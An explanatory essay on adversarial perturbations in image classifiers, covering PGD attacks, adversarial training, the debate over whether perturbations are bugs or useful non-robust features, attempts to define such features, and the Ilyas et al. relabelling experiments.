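# Are adversarial perturbations generalising features, and what would that mean for robustness?

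## What are adversarial perturbations, and what is the dispute about?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. These programs, now usually neural networks, take an image and return a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "pig" or "airliner". Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too slight for a person to see could make an accurate neural network misclassify an image. Researchers soon learned to produce such changes with little computation and to train networks that partly resist them, but they have not agreed on why the changes work. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the changes alter real patterns in the data that also help a network classify new images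 correctly. If that is right, a network that ignores the changes must also ignore useful information.

A common illustration uses two versions of a pig photograph that look the same to a person but that a neural network classifies differently. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) add a faint layer of what looks like noise to the photograph, which changes the network's classification to "airliner". In a version from Sharan's (2025) course slides, the network classifies the original as "pig" with 90% confidence and the altered photograph as "airplane" with 99.9% confidence.

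The network receives an image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image. A norm measures how large δ is. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that δ may have.

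The choice of norm determines what kind of change counts as small. An L∞ budget of 8/255, common for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to 3% of its range. Ilyas and colleagues mostly used an L2 budget of 0.5, which allows a change of about 0.009 to each of the 3,072 values if spread evenly, or a change of half the range to a single value. Both budgets only approximate what a person would not notice. Viewers would still recognise the pig if it were rotated by a few degrees, but the rotation would change so many values by so much that it would normally exceed both budgets.

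### Computing an attack

Training and attacking use the same machinery. Both start from a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a network with parameters θ gives a low score to the correct label y of an image x. Standard training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over many labelled images. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

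The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it for a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction hurts. The standard attack today, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes smaller steps and looks again after each:

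1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move the image a short distance α in the direction that raises the loss. Under an L∞ budget, every value moves by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If the image has left the budget, pull it back to the nearest permitted image. Under an L∞ budget this means clipping each value to within ε of the original.
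5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back, the L∞ version is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "airliner" for a picture of a pig, lowers the loss for "airliner" instead of raising the loss for "pig". Most of the experiments in the dispute use this targeted form of attack.

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise of the same size seldom changes the network's answer, according to lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues. PGD is a local search, so it isn't guaranteed to find the permitted image with the highest loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with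 very similar losses and no outliers. The team conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. The goal is to find parameters θ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

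In practice, the programmer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current network, and updates θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images under their correct labels. The next batch needs fresh perturbations because the network has changed and the old ones may no longer fool it. Danskin's theorem justifies the update, since it states that the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case input. Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. The method takes more computation than ordinary training, because seven PGD steps add seven gradient calculations to every update.

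Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget, so it is an upper estimate that a better attack can lower. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially in 2017 had a standard accuracy of 87.3%. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

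Without adversarial training, a network's robust accuracy is usually close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues reported that a network with standard training had 95.25% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.0% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5. Their adversarially trained network had 90.83% standard accuracy and 70.90% robust accuracy. These are early figures, but a theory of adversarial perturbations has to explain why adversarial training makes networks much more robust and somewhat less accurate.

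Another is transfer, where a perturbation computed for one network also causes errors in a different one. Szegedy and colleagues found that networks with different designs, or with different training images, often misclassify the same perturbed picture. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) measured transfer on CIFAR-10 with targeted PGD attacks. A perturbation computed for one network also produced the chosen wrong class in a freshly trained network of the same design 52.1% of the time under an L∞ budget of 8/255, and 82.5% of the time under a large L2 budget of 2.5. An attacker who cannot inspect a network can therefore develop perturbations on a substitute. Transfer also makes it hard to attribute the weakness to accidents of a single training run.

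### Bugs or features

In a reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues spell out two competing accounts of adversarial perturbations. Suppose a classifier computes many quantities from an image, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. One quantity, f, has a large weight, and a tiny change to the pixels is enough to make f positive or negative.

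In the bugs picture, f is unrelated to what natural images show, and the classifier is oversensitive to it because of overfitting or some other defect of training. If f stays near zero on ordinary photographs, its large weight does no visible harm until an attacker pushes f away from zero. In the features picture, f predicts the label. It might respond to a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of airliners than in photographs of pigs. f gets its large weight in training because it improves the classifier's predictions, and an attacker who adds the texture to the pig is adding real evidence of an airliner, though the evidence is weak and imperceptible.

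Attacks look the same whether perturbations are features or bugs, but the information in the perturbations differs. Ilyas and colleagues tested for this difference by training a new network on perturbed images labelled with the attacker's target class. The network then classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The features picture also gives a simple account of transfer. Networks that learn from the same kind of data pick up the same useful patterns, so a perturbation that manipulates those patterns works on all of them. The bugs picture requires a further explanation of why separately trained networks share a defect.

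The 2019 paper claims less than its title suggests. It allows in a footnote that adversarial vulnerability may also arise in other ways, and in their reply Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. The reply was part of a discussion in the online journal *Distill*, which Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) introduce and summarise in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Nakkiran, one of the commentators, holds that both pictures are true, since ordinary PGD finds features but a different search finds bugs. So hardly anyone in the debate defends either picture as the whole truth. They disagree about how much of the vulnerability each explains, and about whether the experiment detects patterns in the data.

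### Explanations before 2019

Earlier accounts mostly located the trouble in the shape of the classifier or in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

**Local linearity.** Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the n weights have average size m, and an attacker raises values with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε, the score rises by εmn. Changes too small to see in any one pixel can therefore add up to a large change in the score. In a photograph with 150,000 values and weights of similar size, shifting every value this way by one step in 255 changes the score as much as moving about 590 values across their full range. Random shifts of the same size largely cancel, and typically have the effect of moving only one or two values that far. On real data, a simple linear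 model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under the one-step attack at an L∞ budget of 0.25.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to fail in the same way, and that this also explains transfer. Ilyas and colleagues replied that some successful perturbations violate local linearity, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports direct evidence against the strict version of the theory. Images and their perturbed counterparts do not lie in the same linear region of a network, and the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. The summing of many tiny effects remains a partial explanation of why small perturbations are enough. It does not settle whether the exploited weights follow a predictive pattern, so it is compatible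 with perturbations being either bugs or features.

**Boundary tilting.** Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed in 2016 that natural images occupy only a thin sheet in the space of possible pixel arrays. In their account, training fixes where the boundary between two classes crosses the sheet but hardly constrains the boundary elsewhere. The boundary can therefore tilt until it lies close to the sheet, where a small step off the sheet crosses it. They attributed this to overfitting and looked to regularisation, the usual remedy for overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues argued from their experiment that overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because a network can learn to classify new photographs from the perturbations.

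**Concentration of measure.** Nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Several groups proved that, for certain data distributions, this kind of concentration puts a large share of inputs near any boundary a classifier could draw, so no classifier can be robust. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such barriers might also exist for real images, but objected that adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks on standard datasets, which a strict impossibility would rule out for perturbations of the size in question.

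**Test error in noise.** Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues in 2016, and Nic Ford and colleagues in 2019, linked adversarial perturbations to ordinary mistakes on noisy images. If a classifier errs on even a small share of the randomly corrupted versions of a picture, then in high dimensions the nearest error must lie close to the picture, and an attacker only has to find it. Ilyas and colleagues called this a natural explanation, but one that assumes the errors in noise without explaining them. Both kinds of error may come from the classifier's reliance on faint but useful patterns, since noise would disturb those patterns before it disturbed an object's outline.

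Another proposal is that robust classification simply needs more training data. This fits the features account, because a network that must discard some patterns has less to learn from in each image. Researchers also continued to look for causes inside the network after 2019. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another.

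### Three meanings of "spurious"

Much of the argument depends on whether the patterns behind adversarial perturbations are "spurious correlations", a phrase people use in at least three different senses.

It can mean a pattern that is absent from the data distribution, the whole population of images from which training and test images come. In this case, the network responds to some direction in pixel space because of its design or its random starting weights, and that direction would have no link to the label in any set of photographs, however large.

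It can mean a coincidence in the training sample. Among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, one class may happen to have slightly brighter corners than the others. A network can learn this difference, but new images from the same source will not share it.

It can also mean a pattern that holds throughout the distribution but fails when conditions change. Aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky in both the training and test images, so blue is good evidence of an aeroplane in either set, but it doesn't help identify one photographed in a hangar.

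The 2019 experiment can test for patterns absent from the distribution and for coincidences of the sample, because a network that had learned only these from the perturbations would do no better than chance on unmodified test photographs. The experiment gives no evidence about patterns of the blue-sky kind. The test photographs come from the same distribution as the training images, so a pattern that would fail elsewhere still helps predict their labels. A perturbation can therefore alter a "feature" in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues that a careful person would call spurious.

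The answer affects whether robustness can arise as a by-product of general progress. Engstrom and colleagues write that it would be good news if adversarial perturbations were bugs, because reducing overfitting and other defects might then be enough. If they are useful features, such improvements would not remove them, because standard training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label. Developers would have to decide which patterns the network should disregard and build that decision into the training, as adversarial training does through its choice of norm and budget.

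## What exactly is a useful but non-robust feature?

The dispute is about patterns that predict the label, but that a small perturbation can change so that they indicate the wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues defined these patterns precisely for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and their definitions extend easily to more classes.

### The 2019 definitions

A feature, f, is any function that takes an image and returns a number. It could return how furry the image looks, the brightness of one pixel, or the entire output of a neural network. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution. Without the rescaling, doubling a feature would double its score, and without the shift, a constant function would count as predictive whenever one class was more common than the other.

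The usefulness of a feature is its correlation with the label:

usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

E is the average over the data distribution. The product y · f(x) is positive when f has the same sign as the label, so a feature that usually agrees with the label scores well above zero. After the rescaling, no feature can score above 1. A feature that correlates negatively with the label is just as informative, since −f is useful.

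Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

robust usefulness = E[ inf over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ]

The infimum, "inf", is the lowest value the attacker can force. The attacker knows the label and may choose a different δ for each image. A useful feature is robust if its robust usefulness stays above zero. It is non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive but its robust usefulness is negative, which means the attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

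The cut at zero is crude, because a feature that falls from 0.98 to 0.01 still counts as robust.

### Why ordinary training treats both kinds alike

Ilyas and colleagues describe a classifier as a weighted sum of features, followed by a decision based on the sign:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the last layer before the class scores, and the final layer supplies the weights w_f and the constant b. The simplest loss for such a classifier is the negative of its average agreement with the label. Multiplying it out gives

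loss = −E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ] = −b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ]

Each feature affects this loss only through its usefulness. If the shape of an ear and a faint texture both have a usefulness of 0.3, raising either weight by the same amount lowers the loss equally, even if an attacker could reverse the texture but not the ear. Under the losses used in practice, such as the logistic loss, the best weight for a feature also depends on how much it duplicates other features. But these losses also use only unperturbed images, so f(x + δ) does not appear in them.

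Adversarial training replaces x with the worst permitted x + δ. For a classifier with a single feature and a positive weight, the feature's part of the loss becomes −w_f times its robust usefulness. A non-robust feature now raises the loss, so training pushes its weight towards zero. With several features, the terms no longer add up, because the attacker must choose one δ for all of them, and the δ that most harms one feature may do little to another. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as preventing the classifier from learning a useful but non-robust *combination* of features.

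### A formula for linear features

Robust usefulness is hard to compute for an arbitrary function, since it requires finding the worst perturbation of every image. Goh (2019) derived an exact formula for the robust usefulness of linear features in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, a comment in the *Distill* discussion.

A linear feature multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score aᵀx. Suppose that every pixel value has mean zero over the data. The score then also has mean zero, and its standard deviation is

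‖a‖_Σ = √(aᵀΣa), where Σ = E[xxᵀ]

The matrix Σ records how the pixel values vary together in natural images. The Σ-norm of a is therefore the amount by which the score typically varies from one natural image to another. Dividing by it gives a feature with variance 1:

f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ

Because f is linear, the effect of a perturbation separates from the rest:

y · f(x + δ) = y · f(x) + y · aᵀδ / ‖a‖_Σ

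The attacker controls only aᵀδ, which does not depend on the image. The budget permits −δ whenever it permits δ, so the attacker can do equal damage under either label. The lowest possible value of aᵀδ is −ε‖a‖*, where the dual norm ‖a‖* is the largest value of aᵀδ over all δ of size at most 1.

The dual norm depends on how the attacker's budget measures size. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker's best move is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues described, a shift of ε in every value against the sign of its weight, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an L2 budget, the best move is straight along −a, and the dual norm is the ordinary length of a. In both cases

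robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / ‖a‖_Σ

The subtracted term is how far the attacker can push the score, measured in standard deviations of its natural variation. A linear feature is fragile when it varies little among natural images but a small perturbation can move it a long way. The term does not depend on the label, so both predictive and unpredictive features can be fragile. Since usefulness cannot exceed 1, a useful linear feature with a subtracted term above 1 is always non-robust.

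### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already described a toy dataset with both kinds of feature. Each "image" has one strong coordinate and many weak ones. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the strong coordinate, also +1 or −1, matches it 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.05y and variance 1, so each has the same sign as the label only 52% of the time. The attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.1 (an L∞ budget of 0.1).

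The average of the weak coordinates is a much better guide than any one of them. Its usefulness follows in four steps:

1. Given the label, the average has mean 0.05y. Averaging 10,000 independent values divides the variance by 10,000, so the standard deviation around that mean is 0.01.
2. Over both labels together, the average has mean 0. Its variance is 0.05² + 0.01² = 0.0026, so its standard deviation is about 0.051. This is the Σ-norm.
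3. Before normalisation, its correlation with the label is E[y · average] = 0.05.
4. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a usefulness of 0.05 / 0.051 ≈ 0.98.

The average gives each of the 10,000 weak coordinates a weight of 1/10,000, so the dual norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values, is 1. The subtracted term is therefore 0.1 × 1 / 0.051 ≈ 1.96, and robust usefulness is 0.98 − 1.96 = −0.98. The attacker moves every weak coordinate by 0.1 against the label, which changes the mean from 0.05y to −0.05y, so the weak coordinates look as they would if the image belonged to the other class.

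The strong coordinate already has mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. Its only weight is 1, so both norms equal 1, the subtracted term is 0.1, and its robust usefulness is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The attacker can turn +1 into 0.9 but cannot change its sign, so a classifier that used only this coordinate would still be right 95% of the time under attack.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the choice of norm as much as on the feature itself. If the attacker instead has an L2 budget of 2, they can shift all 10,000 weak coordinates by only 0.02 each, which leaves the average pointing to the right class. But they can change the strong coordinate from +1 to −1 by using the whole budget on it.

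| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness, L∞ budget 0.1 | Robust usefulness, L2 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak coordinate | 0.05 | −0.05 | −1.95 |
| Average of the weak coordinates | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0.59 |
| Strong coordinate | 0.90 | 0.80 | −1.10 |

The average is non-robust under the L∞ budget and robust under the L2 budget, and the strong coordinate is the reverse. So whether a feature is non-robust depends on both the data and which changes someone chooses to count as small.

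Under an L∞ budget of ε, a single coordinate helps a robust linear classifier only if its correlation with the label, before normalisation, is at least ε. Tsipras and colleagues derived this rule, and Goh's formula also gives it. They tested it on handwritten 5s and 7s, with each pixel as a feature. A linear classifier with standard training put weight on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one put none on pixels below a threshold. Tsipras and colleagues also pointed out that some of the weak correlations might be coincidences of the training sample, which the definition does not cover because it averages over the whole distribution.

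### Mixtures that satisfy the definition

Goh used the formula to look for useful non-robust features in real images, with the task of separating trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The candidates were the singular vectors of the data, which are the independent directions along which the images vary. Against an L2 attacker, the directions capturing fine detail were both less robust and less useful than those capturing coarse structure. None was clearly both useful and non-robust, so Goh constructed such features in two ways.

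One was an ensemble, which Goh built by discarding every direction above a chosen level of robustness and adding up the rest, each with the sign of its correlation with the label. Like the weak coordinates of Tsipras and colleagues, these many weak signals combined into a useful feature that an attacker could reverse. Goh considered this the closest match to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

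The other construction blended a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. The toy dataset shows how little of the useless feature is enough. Add one more coordinate, z, which is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and has nothing to do with the label. Normalised, it becomes z / 0.01. Now combine it with the strong coordinate:

f = 0.995 × (strong coordinate) + 0.1 × (z / 0.01)

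This feature has variance 1, because 0.995² + 0.1² ≈ 1. Its usefulness is 0.995 × 0.90 ≈ 0.90, nearly that of the strong coordinate alone. But the weight on z is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, so the absolute weights add up to 10.995, and a perturbation with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can reduce usefulness by about 1.10. Robust usefulness is therefore about −0.20.

By the 2019 definition, this mixture is a useful non-robust feature, although everything predictive in it is robust and the attacker succeeds mainly by disturbing the noise. A classifier that relied on it would fit the view that adversarial examples are bugs. Removing z would eliminate the vulnerability without reducing accuracy, whereas making the weak coordinates robust would mean losing their predictive information. The mixture and the weak coordinates both meet the definition, even though the dispute is about the difference between them. Goh wrote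 that a definition that separates the two "remains an open problem for the machine learning community".

Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point in a remark in their paper, but argued that their experiments show more than the definition captures. The relevant experiment trains a new network on the permuted-target set, in which every image is perturbed towards a new class, determined by its true class, and labelled as that new class. Engstrom and colleagues explain in their reply that if the perturbations worked only on mixtures like Goh's, the attack would alter the useless part and leave the predictive part still indicating the original class. A network trained on this set would learn to connect the predictive part with the wrong label, and would then misclassify ordinary photographs. In the experiment, the new network classified ordinary photographs with accuracy well above chance.

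This is a good answer to the suggestion that mixtures explain everything, but it assumes that the new network can learn the predictive part separately from the noise. Suppose networks of a certain design could compute only the mixture f, not its separate parts. The attack would have made f agree with the new label on every training image, so the new network would learn to rely on f. Since f also predicts the labels of ordinary photographs, the network would do well on them even though the attacker had changed only the noise. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of different designs also learned from the set, which makes such a shared limitation less likely but does not rule it out. The experiment also does not measure what share of a network's vulnerability comes from mixtures.

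### The charge that the definition is vacuous

Nakkiran went further than Goh and called the definition vacuous, arguing that every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense. For every robust feature, there is also a non-robust one that matches it on all the data.

We can build such a twin from the strong coordinate, which is always exactly +1 or −1 in the data. The twin equals the coordinate at those two values and has the opposite sign everywhere else. The two features agree on every natural input, so the twin also has a usefulness of 0.90. But an attacker can reverse the twin by changing the coordinate from 1 to 0.999, so its robust usefulness is −1. Similar constructions are possible for real images, because nearly all possible arrays of pixels never occur as photographs.

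The twin is artificial, but the same problem arises with an ordinary classifier. For example, a two-class network might output +1 or −1, err equally often on both classes, and have 95% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Its output maps images to numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so it is a feature. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and its robust usefulness is −1. Every accurate but vulnerable classifier of this kind therefore supplies a useful non-robust feature, even if its vulnerability comes entirely from overfitting. Since adversarial perturbations already imply that such features exist, the existence of the features alone cannot explain the perturbations.

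Nakkiran wanted an "intrinsic" definition, one that depends only on the geometry of the data distribution and not on the family of classifiers or the training sample, but knew of no satisfactory one. Engstrom and colleagues responded to Nakkiran's experiments but did not address the charge that the definition is vacuous. The closest they came was conceding, elsewhere in the reply, that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features behind adversarial perturbations. Limiting the definition to functions that networks learn would exclude most artificial twins, but what counts as a non-robust feature would then depend partly on the networks, which is what Nakkiran objected to.

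Unlike the definition, their experiment can fail, and it did when Nakkiran repeated it with perturbations designed not to transfer. The charge therefore holds against the formal definition but not against the experimental claim, which then needs its own definition.

### Attempts at a better definition

Later researchers have repaired parts of the definition, but no version has both excluded Goh's mixtures and met Nakkiran's demand for a property of the data alone. A common change is to restrict which functions count as features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) and *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) both define features as the outputs of individual neurons in a network's last layer before the classifier. This gives researchers a short, concrete list to measure, but it ties the features to one trained network. It also doesn't exclude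 mixtures, since a neuron may compute one. Two neurons might contain the same noise with opposite signs. Each would be non-robust alone, but adding them would cancel the noise and give a robust classifier.

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) derived a list of features without using trained weights. In theory, an extremely wide network trained in tiny steps makes its predictions with the neural tangent kernel, a fixed function that compares pairs of images and is determined by the architecture. Each eigenvector of the kernel over the training images gives a feature, and the network learns features with larger eigenvalues earlier. Tsilivis and Kempe scored the features by their accuracy as classifiers instead of by correlation. The robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, and the leading features looked much the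 same across several architectures.

The list generally excludes arbitrary blends of two such features and arbitrary twins, so the kernel definition removes much of the freedom that Goh and Nakkiran exploited. The definition still depends on the architecture, though, and practical networks often depart from the theory because their kernels change substantially during training.

An older proposal comes closer to being intrinsic, because it uses only the data and a measure of distance. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) treats data points as the nodes of a graph and links those that lie close together. It then looks for an assignment of values with mean 0 and variance 1 that differs as little as possible between neighbours. Because it doesn't use the labels, it describes what makes a feature robust but doesn't identify which fragile features are predictive.

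*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which a feature is useful only if networks can learn from it under several kinds of training. Besides ordinary training on labels, the researchers used three kinds that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches of an image. For each kind, they trained a network on images that kept only the feature being tested, fitted a simple linear classifier to what the network had learned, and divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original images. The feature's score was the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. The score measures how widely a feature helps across kinds of training, rather than whether it predicts labels, so a pattern that is good evidence of an airliner in new photographs can still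 score low if it is of little help in filling in a hidden patch.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, kept the 2019 formulas but tried to measure whether a given perturbation alters a feature of the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed class, and one near 0 means the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network. As a check, they applied the random flips, crops and colour changes they had used in training. Ordinary PGD perturbations still produced the attacker's chosen class 95.1% of the time, but perturbations designed not to transfer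 did so only 3.9% of the time.

Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two types probably lie on a continuum, and that the measure may fail where separate training runs produce very different networks. The measure will also wrongly count a weakness as a feature of the data if all the copies have that weakness because they share an architecture.

Researchers still use the term in different ways. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, describe the definition in words and refer to the 2019 paper for the formulas. In their version, a feature is non-robust if it points to another class after the perturbation that most harms the whole network, which need not be the worst perturbation for that feature. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studies a toy network that must reproduce its own input, and calls an input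 coordinate non-robust if an attack changes it substantially. This network has no class labels to predict, so its non-robust coordinates do not correspond to the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues set out to describe.

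## Can a classifier learn from adversarial perturbations alone?

Under the 2019 definition, any accurate but vulnerable classifier provides a useful non-robust feature, so the case for the features picture depends on an experiment. Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which an image's visible content is either uninformative or misleading about its label, and only an adversarial perturbation links the image to that label. They then tested whether a network trained on such a set could classify ordinary photographs correctly.

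### The procedure

The experiment involves two networks, trained one after the other:

1. Train a network on ordinary images with standard training. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common design with 50 layers.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Run targeted PGD against the first network to find a perturbation, within the budget, that makes it classify the image as the target.
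4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from random starting weights on the perturbed images and their new labels, again with standard training.
6. Test the new network on untouched test images with their true labels.

On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 0.5, and PGD took 100 steps of length 0.1. Five steps in a straight line would use up the budget, so PGD uses most of its steps to find a better perturbation of the same size. Ilyas and colleagues also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and fish. The L2 budget there was 3, which, spread evenly, allows slightly less change per pixel value than on CIFAR-10 because ImageNet photographs contain many more values.

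For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog might be given the target class "frog". PGD changes the pixel values until the first network classifies the picture as a frog, though a person still sees a dog. The picture then goes into the new training set with the label "frog". The second network can lower its loss on this picture by memorising it, by associating the shape of a dog with the label "frog", or by associating the faint pattern that PGD added with that label. Only the last would help it recognise real frogs in the test set, and only if photographs of real frogs contain the same pattern.

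### Random and permuted targets

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. For the random-target set, they drew each image's target from all the classes with equal probability. About a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images therefore keep their true label by chance. The images labelled "frog" show all ten classes in similar numbers, so the object a person sees in an image doesn't help predict its label.

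In the permuted-target set, the target is always the next class on the list. Every dog is labelled "frog", every frog "horse", and every truck, the last class, "airplane". Visible content now predicts the training labels perfectly, but a network that learned from shapes would call every dog in a test set of ordinary photographs a frog and score close to 0%. To score well, a network has to learn the faint patterns, even though the shapes are an equally good guide to the training labels.

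The permuted-target set also closes a loophole. A perturbation that is too small to reverse a robust feature can still nudge it towards the target. In the random-target set, where robust features are otherwise uninformative, a network could learn from these nudges. The toy dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, with its one strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones, shows the effect. Suppose an attacker moves every coordinate by 0.1 towards a new label, chosen by a coin flip in the random-target version and always the opposite of the true label in the permuted-target version. The correlations with the new label are then:

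| Feature | Original data | Random-target | Permuted-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.88 |
| Average of the weak coordinates | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

In the random-target version, the strong coordinate keeps a positive correlation of 0.10 with the label. A classifier that used only this coordinate, with a positive weight, would be right on 95% of ordinary examples without having learned any non-robust features. In the permuted-target version, the correlation is negative, so a classifier that relied on the coordinate would be right only 5% of the time. Success on the permuted-target set is therefore stronger evidence that a classifier has learned non-robust features.

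### Test accuracies

Ilyas and colleagues reported these accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing every class equally often | 10% | 11% |

Restricted ImageNet's classes are very unequal in size, which makes its 64.4% in the last row harder to interpret. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in it, so a program that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time, not far below 64.4%, if the test images are spread evenly over those classes. But the permuted-target set gives a network no reason to answer "dog" by default. If the classes are numbered in the order in which Ilyas and colleagues list them, all the dog pictures are labelled "cat", and only the insect pictures, about a tenth of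 the set, are labelled "dog". A network that had learned only which label is most common would always answer "cat" and be right about 2% of the time.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built both CIFAR-10 sets again with the same budget and relabelling, but ran PGD against an adversarially trained network. The perturbations mostly failed to change that network's answer. New networks trained on these sets reached 25.2% accuracy for random targets and 5.8% for permuted targets. The original results therefore depend on what PGD adds when it attacks a vulnerable network, since small changes and false labels alone do not teach a network to classify photographs. The control accuracies are also a fairer baseline than the 10% expected from guessing. The baseline for permuted targets is lower than 10% because the visible content misleads the network, while the one for random targets is well above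 it, possibly because of the nudges to robust features.

The original networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers later built from new photographs. The network trained on random targets had 55% accuracy and the one trained on permuted targets had 44%, so years of tuning to the standard test images don't explain the results.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on the permuted-target set they had made with the ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from this set were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations when trained normally instead. The relationship held when, at Nakkiran's suggestion, they counted only attacks that produced the chosen wrong class. Five designs are a small sample, but the features hypothesis predicts this result if networks share vulnerabilities because they learn the same patterns.

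### Shapes against faint patterns

In the permuted-target set, a network can learn the labels from the perturbations or from the shapes in the images. On ordinary photographs, relying on the perturbations' features would lead it to the true class, and relying on shapes would lead it to the next class on the list. In an appendix, Ilyas and colleagues report that the new network gave the true class for 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and the next class for 16.2%. When the training perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%.

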